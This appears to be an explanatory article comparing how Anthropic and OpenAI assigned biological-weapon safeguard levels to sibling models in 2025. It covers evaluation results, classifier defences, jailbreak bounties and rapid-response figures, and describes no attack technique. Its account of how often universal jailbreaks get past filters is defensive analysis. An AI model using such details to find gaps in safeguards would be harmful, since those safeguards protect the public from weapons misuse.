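# Releasing sibling AI models under different biological safeguard levels in 2025

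## How developers set biological safeguard levels, and how one launch came to carry two

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under different safeguards. The two models shared a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic put Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a strict standard that it was activating for the first time, according to The Decoder, and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, the baseline for all its earlier models. It treated them differently chiefly because of concern about biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough for its policy to call for ASL-3, and it judged that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need it.

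On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which is several models under one name. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. In the introduction to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a designation that brings extra safeguards. It did not say the same of gpt-5-main.

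Sibling models come from the same developer and generation but differ in size, speed or reasoning effort. A split release puts them under different levels of protection. The level of protection matters commercially as well as for safety. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its new filters would need extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. A developer that can limit such measures to one model can sell the others without them.

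### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard level

Both companies follow policies they wrote for themselves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the Claude launch, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April. Under both, the process is much the same. The developer describes in advance an ability that would make some severe harm markedly more likely (a capability threshold) and the protections it will need once a model has that ability. It then tests each model and can release it with ordinary protections if it falls well short of the threshold. A model that reaches the threshold has to wait until the stronger protections are in place.

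Anthropic defends this arrangement as proportionate, saying it wants its most stringent safeguards on the models that pose the greater risk and more flexibility for the rest. The company stated this as a general principle, but it comes close to an argument for split releases.

Anthropic's threshold here is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, where "counterfactual" means beyond the help the novice would have had anyway. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the two thresholds concern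 roughly the same kind of person.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High (biology and chemistry) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, and enough to enable the act |
| To do what | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
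| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |
| Next threshold up | CBRN-4: substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | Critical: help to an expert in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can engineer a threat without human intervention |

The differences in wording make OpenAI's threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. It is easier because OpenAI uses an earlier baseline year, so more of a model's help counts as new. It is harder because OpenAI requires that the help enable the novice to create the threat, while Anthropic requires only that it be significant. Anthropic's text is also inconsistent on a related point. Its summary refers to people who create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, but the detailed definition in the appendix says "obtaining, producing, or deploying", and a model could meet the latter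 by helping with a single stage.

The internal testing behind both companies' thresholds was in biology, so the thresholds differ less in scope than they appear to. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories in April 2025, and it uses biological tests as the indicator for chemistry too. Anthropic runs no tests of its own on chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons and leaves those to government partners.

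Neither company sets a numerical threshold. Anthropic says in footnotes that it is unsure how to choose a specific one, that it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would worry it, and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. The wording alone will rarely settle whether a model crosses a threshold, so someone has to make a judgment.

### What the levels demand

Like ASL-3, ASL-2 covers how Anthropic deploys a model and how it secures the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. For deployment under ASL-2, Anthropic publishes a model card, enforces a usage policy, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs automated detection of misuse. It also filters customers' fine-tuning data and pays a bounty for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably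 defeat a model's refusals. Security under ASL-2 must stop most opportunistic attackers.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic must plan for more determined attackers and show that its protections are robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability that triggered the level. It must map the threats, layer its defences, and use red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker) to show that realistic adversaries are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. The company must also fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor what gets through, set terms for trusted users who need fewer restrictions, and meet the same criteria when a partner hosts the model. For Opus 4, the main safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs as they are produced and block a narrow class of biological weapons content.

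The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and some insiders, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy to narrow which insiders are covered. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, and an amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The company calls the revision minor, but it meant that the standard stopped covering the employees closest to the weights in the week before the first model had to meet it. ASL-3 was therefore somewhat narrower at launch than it had been in April.

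A High designation has the same two parts. OpenAI must have misuse safeguards that meet the High standard before it releases the model externally, and security controls of the same standard. It groups the misuse safeguards by the argument each would support: that users cannot get the dangerous answer out of the model, that monitoring will catch those who do before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI gives examples of measures for each argument but does not commit to any of them. The security section is more definite. It calls for layered defences, tightly limited access and independent audits but, unlike Anthropic's policy, does not list the attackers that the controls must withstand.

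The two policies differ more below the threshold for heightened safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-2 is a written standard, so an outsider can ask whether Sonnet 4 met it. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent, since version 2 dropped the old "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part. OpenAI's general safety practices still cover a model it does not treat as High, but there is no named level against which to check that model.

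### When the tests cannot settle it

Much of the testing measures uplift, or how much better people perform a task with a model than with ordinary resources alone. In Anthropic's trial of the Claude 4 models, one group used only basic internet resources to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while other groups also used Claude. If an assisted group scores twice as high as the unassisted one, the uplift is 2×. In its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8× or less acceptable and one of 5× or more a significant additional risk.

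Anthropic's long virology tasks, which a model works through by itself with software tools, had two thresholds. A score below the rule-out threshold of 50% indicated that the model lacked the capability, and a score above the rule-in threshold of 80% indicated that the capability was present. The wide gap between the two was deliberate, and a score that fell within it called for more evaluation. Such tests are better at ruling a capability out than at ruling it in. A model that can't do the written version of a task is unlikely to help a novice complete the real one, but even with help from a model that does well, a novice may still fail in the laboratory because they lack hands-on skill, which no written test measures.

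A model that refuses to answer a test question scores as though it lacked the knowledge, so both developers test helpful-only models, which are versions without refusal training. Anthropic reasons that it should assume jailbreaks and theft of weights are possible, and that an attacker who managed either would face no refusals. OpenAI calls for testing a version with a negligible refusal rate at its most capable settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. For the Claude 4 decision, Anthropic also compiled the scores achieved by any snapshot of a model during training, because different snapshots were strong in different areas.

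Some models are neither clearly below a threshold nor clearly above it. Anthropic observed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, and in May it had not yet determined this for Opus 4. Under its policy, Anthropic can keep a model at ASL-2 only if it makes an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, it must act as though the model had crossed. In a precautionary designation like this, the developer applies the stricter level because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, although it has not found that it has.

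OpenAI has no such default. Under its framework, the company's advisers can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Treating gpt-5-thinking as High was therefore a choice, which OpenAI made while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence". It described the model as on the cusp of the threshold and said its primary reason was organisational readiness for future, stronger updates.

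Anthropic also wanted its safeguards ready early. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give the next, most advanced one enhanced protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. This would let it get the measures working before it needed them and start learning from their faults. The level for Opus 4 therefore depended partly on the model's place at the top of the range, which was known before the final test results were in. The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4, because only they could justify leaving it at ASL-2. The stricter level was also provisional, as Anthropic said when announcing it that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. For both reasons, Opus 4's designation is a weaker sign of danger than the label suggests.

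### Who decides, and why siblings can part ways

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer is a staff member whose job is to ensure that the company designs and follows the policy properly. According to Anthropic, one internal team tested the Claude 4 models for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, and the two decision-makers received both documents. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the results. Under the policy, the two must report a decision to deploy to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, before the company goes ahead.

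At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person also appoints the panel's members and can decide without the panel's involvement. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Neither company needs outside approval for the level it sets, and at both companies the people who set the level are also responsible for the product launch.

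These people decide the level of each model individually. The first version of Anthropic's policy used "ASL" to label both models and safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using it for models so that it could apply safeguards according to specific capabilities instead of broad model categories. Since then, it may deploy a model if the model is far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the model does not need anything stricter. Sonnet 4 qualified because of its limited capability and Opus 4 because of its safeguards, and the policy did not require the two to match. If Anthropic cannot get ASL-3 protections ready, the policy also allows it to route requests in a sensitive field to a less capable model or, in the worst case, to withdraw the stronger model and offer one from below the threshold.

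OpenAI assesses "covered deployments", which include every frontier model it plans to release and any distilled model (a smaller model trained to reproduce a larger one's behaviour) whose capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI presumes that a model distilled from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need nothing more. It offers no matching presumption for models distilled from one it treats as High. The introduction to the GPT-5 system card applies the High designation to gpt-5-thinking, but in the chapter on capabilities OpenAI writes that it treats "this launch" as High. Read literally, that would include every sibling, although the surrounding sentences concern only gpt-5-thinking.

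The argument that this flexibility served the developers well is that splitting a model family kept their product range broad, kept launches on schedule, and confined the heavier safeguards to one tier.

Each of these can fail without the others. Breadth is a gain only if the stricter safeguards would have made the other siblings less useful or more expensive, but Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and to misfire on a narrow range of traffic. The claim about dates requires evidence that protecting the whole family would have delayed a model, which is not obvious because the ASL-3 measures were already running on the day Sonnet 4 came out. Confinement depends on the capability gap between siblings. It fails if the developer eventually extends the same protections to the smaller models, or if people can get the dangerous help from the model on the lower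 tier.

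## Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4: the test results that separated them

Anthropic measured the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with ten biological tests and published the results in the two models' system card. It listed six as tests for ASL-3, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and three as tests for ASL-4, which concerns help for state programmes. The tenth, on getting past the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders, appears among the results but on neither list.

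Anthropic focused its tests on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. An inconclusive ASL-3 result would not change its plans for Opus 4, which was due to get stronger protections anyway, but it would be a problem for Sonnet 4.

The six ASL-3 tests, one of which consisted of two separate tasks, gave these results:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
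| Acquisition-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant additional risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Expert red-teaming | None fixed | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some areas |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 0.50; rule-in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 0.50; rule-in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
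| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench laboratory questions | Human level on all four parts | Approaching human level | Human level or better on three parts |

### The acquisition-planning trial

Only one test measured how much the models helped novices. Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8–10 up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The assisted groups had Claude with its safeguards removed and with its Research tools and extended thinking mode available, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. The control group had only basic internet resources. Participants could use any software they liked but got no hints on using it. Deloitte,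 a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

Few developers run trials like this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported the uplift, the ratio of each group's average to the control group's, as 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. These figures differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded averages (1.68 and 2.52), presumably because Anthropic divided the scores before rounding them. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53× under an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. Sonnet 4 was therefore only a little more helpful than a model Anthropic had already released at ASL-2, while Opus 4 was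 much more helpful. Every participant, including those who had Opus 4, still made critical failures.

The control group scored 25%, so the 2.8× limit corresponds to a score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 7 points below that and the Sonnet 4 group 28 points below. The 5× line corresponds to 125%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) drew attention to this figure and allowed that it could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic does not give the range. If 100% is the maximum, a group whose every plan was perfect would show an uplift of 4×, and no model could have reached the 5× line.

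Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the 5× threshold but didn't define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%, which is also impossible. If it means the assisted group's own score, 80% would have been enough, and Opus 4 was 17 points short. Unless Anthropic meant the latter, the trial could show that a model was acceptable or leave the question open, but it could never show that a model was dangerous, which is a serious flaw in a test meant to confirm a capability. The flaw mattered less for the decision on Sonnet 4, which depended on the 2.8× threshold.

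The 2.8× threshold also has a weakness, because any ratio is sensitive to its denominator, which here is the control group's average score. Opus 4's 63% would have counted as 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have lowered the average that much. Opus 4's result was below the threshold, but the small margin supports Anthropic's description of it as close enough that the company could not rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4 had much more room, since it would have reached 2.8× only if the control group had averaged 15%, although that is still within the 12% to 38% range covered by Anthropic's "25% ± 13%".

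A different problem affects Sonnet 4 alone, the model that Anthropic most needed to clear. In the only trial with novices, participants used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. The company called the results initial and planned further testing, but did not expect it to change the decision.

How much this matters depends on Anthropic's actual limit. To reach 70%, participants with the released Sonnet 4 would have had to gain 28 points and outscore the Opus 4 group by 7, which is unlikely because Sonnet 4 did worse than Opus 4 on most other tests. But Anthropic had declined to clear Opus 4 at 63%, so in practice its limit was below 70%. If participants with the released Sonnet 4 had scored 52%, about midway between the two groups, the uplift would have been roughly 2.1×. Nothing Anthropic has published shows whether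 it would have cleared a model with that result.

Anthropic regards written trials as a much weaker guide to real attacks, but to be conservative, it used a similar uplift threshold for this trial.

### Expert red-teaming and the long virology tasks

Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with helpful-only and standard versions of the models, trying to get help with difficult problems in weapons development. Anthropic set no pass mark and asked for a detailed report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk.

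The red-teamers reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. The model gave more accurate and complete answers than its predecessors on some topics but still did poorly on other key parts. They noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and placed it close to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

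Of all the tests, this one bore most directly on whether Anthropic could safely release Sonnet 4 with ordinary protections, and the result was clear. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic published only a few sentences of summary. Another team of experts might also have set the limit of acceptable risk somewhere else.

Anthropic developed the long virology tasks with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the company Signature Science. In each task, a model has to design a workflow and the accompanying laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately. For the first task, Anthropic reported the best score from five attempts. For the second, it reported "pass@5", which usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

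Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, just above the 80% rule-in threshold, and 72% on the second, between that and the 50% rule-out threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so both of its results were in the range that Anthropic said would require additional evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true, but a model has to score below the rule-out threshold to pass the test, and Sonnet 4 did not. Its score on the second task was closer to Opus 4's than to the rule-out threshold.

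Sonnet 4's scores may be less concerning than they look. Counting the best of five attempts favours the model. Its score on the second task was also the highest from several snapshots, and Anthropic used a helpful-only version for a portion that the main model refused to do. The improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 was mostly in designing molecular sequences and less in laboratory protocols. None of this changes the thresholds, though, and Anthropic did not argue that 50% was the wrong limit for scores obtained this way.

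Anthropic also described the outcome differently in its two documents of May 2025. In the system card, it wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", while in a footnote to its report on activating ASL-3, it wrote that the improvements "did not approach" those thresholds. The footnote's stronger wording is hard to reconcile with Sonnet 4's score of 0.635 on a test where any score above 0.50 called for further examination.

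### Tests on which the two models scored alike

Deloitte also wrote 33 questions about specific steps in making a biological weapon. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them for comparison: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. Anthropic treated the model's answers as a stand-in for those of a novice with AI help, and set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17 questions. Sonnet 3.7 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 both did so on 18. Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand.

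Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, called the thresholds for these questions and for the uplift trial "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The criticism is fair for the knowledge questions. ASL-3 is about significant help to someone with basic training, and a model could give a novice a great deal of help without matching a specialist with a doctorate on 27 of the 33 questions. A model that beats the specialists on half the questions could still be harmful. The test is even less useful for the decision about the siblings, since both got the same score.

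SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about practical laboratory problems, often with images. In the version Anthropic used, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Anthropic used the expert virologists' average score, 22.1%, as the threshold. All the models it tested scored above that, including Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, while Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Anthropic concluded that the test was saturated, meaning it no longer helped to tell whether a model was below the threshold.

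Ho and Berg call a test "saturated" when models approach a perfect score, and they thought this one was not yet saturated. They also considered it substantially more informative than the other two public benchmarks most common in developers' biological testing, because it targets the unwritten know-how that laboratory work requires. They generally considered low scores on such tests reassuring and high scores ambiguous. Sonnet 4's score therefore gives Anthropic only limited support. It suggests that the model had not advanced on Sonnet 3.7 in this area, but it can't show that either model was safe.

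LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic used four parts of it: interpreting figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. A model reached the threshold only if it matched people on all four. Opus 4 matched or exceeded them on everything except figures, where it was far behind, so it did not reach the threshold. Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 in the same three parts and was approaching the human level. Anthropic ran the questions without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user might have.

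Stein-Perlman also pointed out that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it said LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out ASL-3. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic did not repeat this and simply reported that the models were below the threshold. If the test could not rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, it could hardly do so for a successor that scored higher on three of its four parts.

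Anthropic used SecureBio's gene-synthesis test to score the models' designs for ten pathogens. Each model produced some viable designs and some that would get past screening, but none produced a design that was both viable and able to get past screening. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 again had the same overall result.

The gap between the siblings was also small on the ASL-4 tests. On one, a set of "creative biology" questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1. Answers varied widely between attempts, and taking the best of 30 for each question raised the scores to 0.81 for Opus 4 and 0.74 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic preferred the averages because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That reasoning might also have justified a lower score for Sonnet 4 on the long virology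 tasks, but Anthropic did not apply it there.

Another ASL-4 test, built with Faculty.ai, consisted of six multi-step computational tasks. Every model was clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of them. On one of the other two, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded it. Anthropic noticed that models could sometimes score well by finding or remembering published answers, which was not the skill it wanted to measure. It concluded that both models were still far from ASL-4.

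Finally, an outside expert spent two days testing whether the models could help specialists devise new biological threats. Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7. Several other red-teaming partners had told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These findings could both be true if Opus 4 had become better at helping people with known procedures but no more inventive. That would raise concern at ASL-3, which is about people with basic training, but change the ASL-4 assessment little.

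### From the scores to two different levels

Two results fit the final decision poorly. Opus 4 scored below 2.8× in the planning trial, a level Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company still would not rule out ASL-3. It cleared Sonnet 4 even though that model scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks.

Anthropic says it based the decision on an "overall assessment" of automated tests, the trial, red-teaming and third-party assessments, not on any single score. It uses many tests because a model's ability across the whole process of making a weapon is too complex to estimate from one. It also considered how capabilities had changed during training. Anthropic does not publish thresholds and results that it considers sensitive, but it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners.

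This explanation is convincing for Opus 4. The model was near the limit in the trial and over the rule-in threshold on one virology task, and the red-teamers were worried about it. With those results, Anthropic could not make the affirmative case that its policy required for ASL-2. Ho and Berg agreed that the company was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They argued that the tests could not exclude the possibility that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, though they did not think the tests were strong evidence for it.

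The same requirement made Sonnet 4 the harder case, since doubt was supposed to count against the model, and several of the six ASL-3 tests did little to resolve it. Sonnet 4 scored above the threshold on the virology questions with images and between the thresholds on the long virology tasks. Anthropic had already stopped using LAB-Bench to rule out ASL-3, and it did not trust the grading of the knowledge questions. The remaining tests were the planning trial, which used an earlier snapshot, and the red-teaming.

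The trial and the red-teaming both put Sonnet 4 well below Opus 4 and close to Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4's trial result was far enough below 2.8× that a modest improvement in the released model would not have raised it to that level. But the two tests were not fully independent, because Deloitte graded the trial and also did the red-teaming. Deloitte had also helped build the long virology tasks and written the knowledge questions, so a mistake in its assumptions about how an attacker would proceed could have affected four of the six tests.

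Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic did not explain which tests its conclusion about Sonnet 4 depended on, or what most of the thresholds meant. He added that Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. This is the main weakness in the published case. Anthropic needed to show how far Sonnet 4 was from the threshold, but much of the evidence compares the two models, and it is far better at showing which was more capable.

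The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 gives some support for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards, and Sonnet 4 was only slightly more capable on the tests that mattered most. But Sonnet 3.7 had provided some uplift in trials, and Anthropic had said when releasing it that future models would soon be near or across the threshold. A developer that clears each model because it is only a little better than the last one could pass the threshold without noticing. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing the creative biology questions and declined to treat similar scores as strong grounds for ruling out ASL-4, but it did not raise the point about Sonnet 4 and ASL-3.

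Outsiders also have to trust that the tests brought out what the models could do. Stein-Perlman argued that developers often underestimate their models by giving them too few tools or attempts, and that they publish too little for others to tell how large the error is. Ho and Berg pointed to an incentive to test lightly or report low results, since a finding of danger brings extra safeguards and inconvenience. They would trust third-party tests more. But they credited Anthropic with publishing more than its competitors. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, with more detail on each, against four for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

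Together, the published results are strong evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, moderate evidence that it was below the ASL-3 threshold, and weaker evidence that it was far below the threshold. Retesting the released Sonnet 4 in the planning trial would have been the most direct way to strengthen the case.

Later laboratory evidence suggests that the written tests may have overstated the danger from both models. Anthropic had admitted that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates to the real world, and how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a viral genetics workflow. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with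 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also did not compare Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, and it came too late to inform the decision in May. But it provides no evidence that the large gains novices made on paper with Opus 4 would have carried over to the lab. If those gains would not have carried over, Anthropic more likely erred by applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 unnecessarily than by leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, which was safer than Sonnet 4's virology scores suggested.

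## Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4: what the stricter level required and how both launched

If Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, the extra protections burdened Anthropic and its customers unnecessarily. Some of these burdens grow with the protected model's traffic, so Anthropic avoided them for Sonnet 4 by keeping it at ASL-2. Others fall on the whole company, and putting the two models under different levels did little to reduce them.

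| Measure | Opus 4 (ASL-3) | Sonnet 4 (minimum under ASL-2) | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block biological weapons content | None | On every request |
| Monitoring | Stronger classifiers review traffic afterwards | Automated detection of misuse | Mostly on the model's traffic |
| Bug bounty | For universal jailbreaks of the classifiers | For universal jailbreaks | On a central programme |
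| Rapid response | Retrained classifiers, usually within days | None | On staff, and on users through extra refusals |
| Exemptions | Vetted customers can avoid the classifiers | No classifiers to avoid | On staff who vet customers |
| Security | More than 100 new controls | Enough to stop most opportunistic attackers | On the whole company |

### The deployment safeguards on Opus 4

To build the real-time classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language description of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and legitimate uses close to the prohibited ones. It generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic was considering extending them from biological weapons to some other CBRN threats.

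In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Getting them would require a universal jailbreak that left the model's answers accurate and detailed, so the company concentrated on making such jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help, a case it thought less likely.

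In tests before release, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. An earlier public challenge was a harder test because people could try new techniques, in that case against a version of the classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got past it on all eight, and they took an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic warned that the classifiers on Opus 4 might be less robust than the ones in that challenge because they were smaller and it had tuned them to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

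Other measures deal with attacks that get through. Offline monitoring can use more powerful classifiers because nobody is waiting for the answer, but it can't stop harmful text from reaching the user. The bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top payment. The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen customer credentials.

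When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations on it, then train a new classifier to block them. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30–40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying a new classifier could take days. Anthropic expected most of these fixes to take no more than ten days, and attacks that exposed a more basic weakness to take weeks or months to fix.

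Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, but predicted that a highly effective, publicly known one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end of that range, attackers could get past the main barrier on more than 70 days a year, which is a lot for a standard that requires robustness to "persistent attempts". Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, and expected most jailbreaks to also make the model's answers worse. Its reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need help for weeks, because someone who could get everything useful in a day could simply wait until a jailbreak was available.

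Customers with a legitimate need can apply to use the model without the classifiers. Anthropic staff check whether the organisation is genuine and has followed the company's usage policy, and how well it protects its information. They monitor exempt customers and can turn the classifiers back on. Anthropic limits the exemptions to organisations with which it already has a relationship, so an established laboratory is better placed to get one than an independent researcher or a student.

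### What it costs to filter one model's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported the first public measurements four months before the launch. A version designed to block chemical weapons information required 23.7% more computation. It also increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. An earlier prototype had been much more likely to refuse.

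Neither figure describes the system on Opus 4, for which Anthropic said only that it expected "moderate" computing overhead. The company had earlier used the same word for the 23.7% version in a post about its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), so "moderate" could have meant almost a quarter. The true figure for Opus 4 was probably lower, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model, and Opus 4 was more expensive than Sonnet 4.

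Later classifiers needed much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system in which a check that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first check reuses calculations the main model has already made. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Opus 4.

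Cunningham and colleagues also reported a fortyfold reduction in compute, but they measured it against an intermediate design that used about 50% more compute than the original classifiers. The drop from the original overhead of 23.7% to 1% is about 24-fold. Sharma and colleagues had presented the original overhead as compatible with practical use, but the later team, which included several of the same people, wrote that it had limited the classifiers' viability. Anthropic therefore had a stronger commercial reason to keep the classifiers off a high-volume model in May 2025 than it had a year later.

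Averages across all traffic also don't show which users are refused. Opus 4's biology filter might often block a virologist but would rarely affect someone writing software. In Anthropic's tests before release, the classifiers blocked either the question or the answer for 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. The company considered this good coverage, but the test's writers had left out clearly hazardous information, so many of those blocks would be false refusals for a working virologist.

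Fixing jailbreaks can increase false refusals. In the retraining experiment, false refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data could probably reverse the increase. In the meantime, releasing the two models under different safeguard levels benefited biologists, who could use Sonnet 4 without applying for an exemption.

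### Security for the whole company

Security costs are much harder to assign to one model. Anthropic's new controls included requiring any employee who wanted access to model weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, with access expiring automatically. The company also restricted its computers to approved software, tightened the review of code changes and set up decoys to catch intruders.

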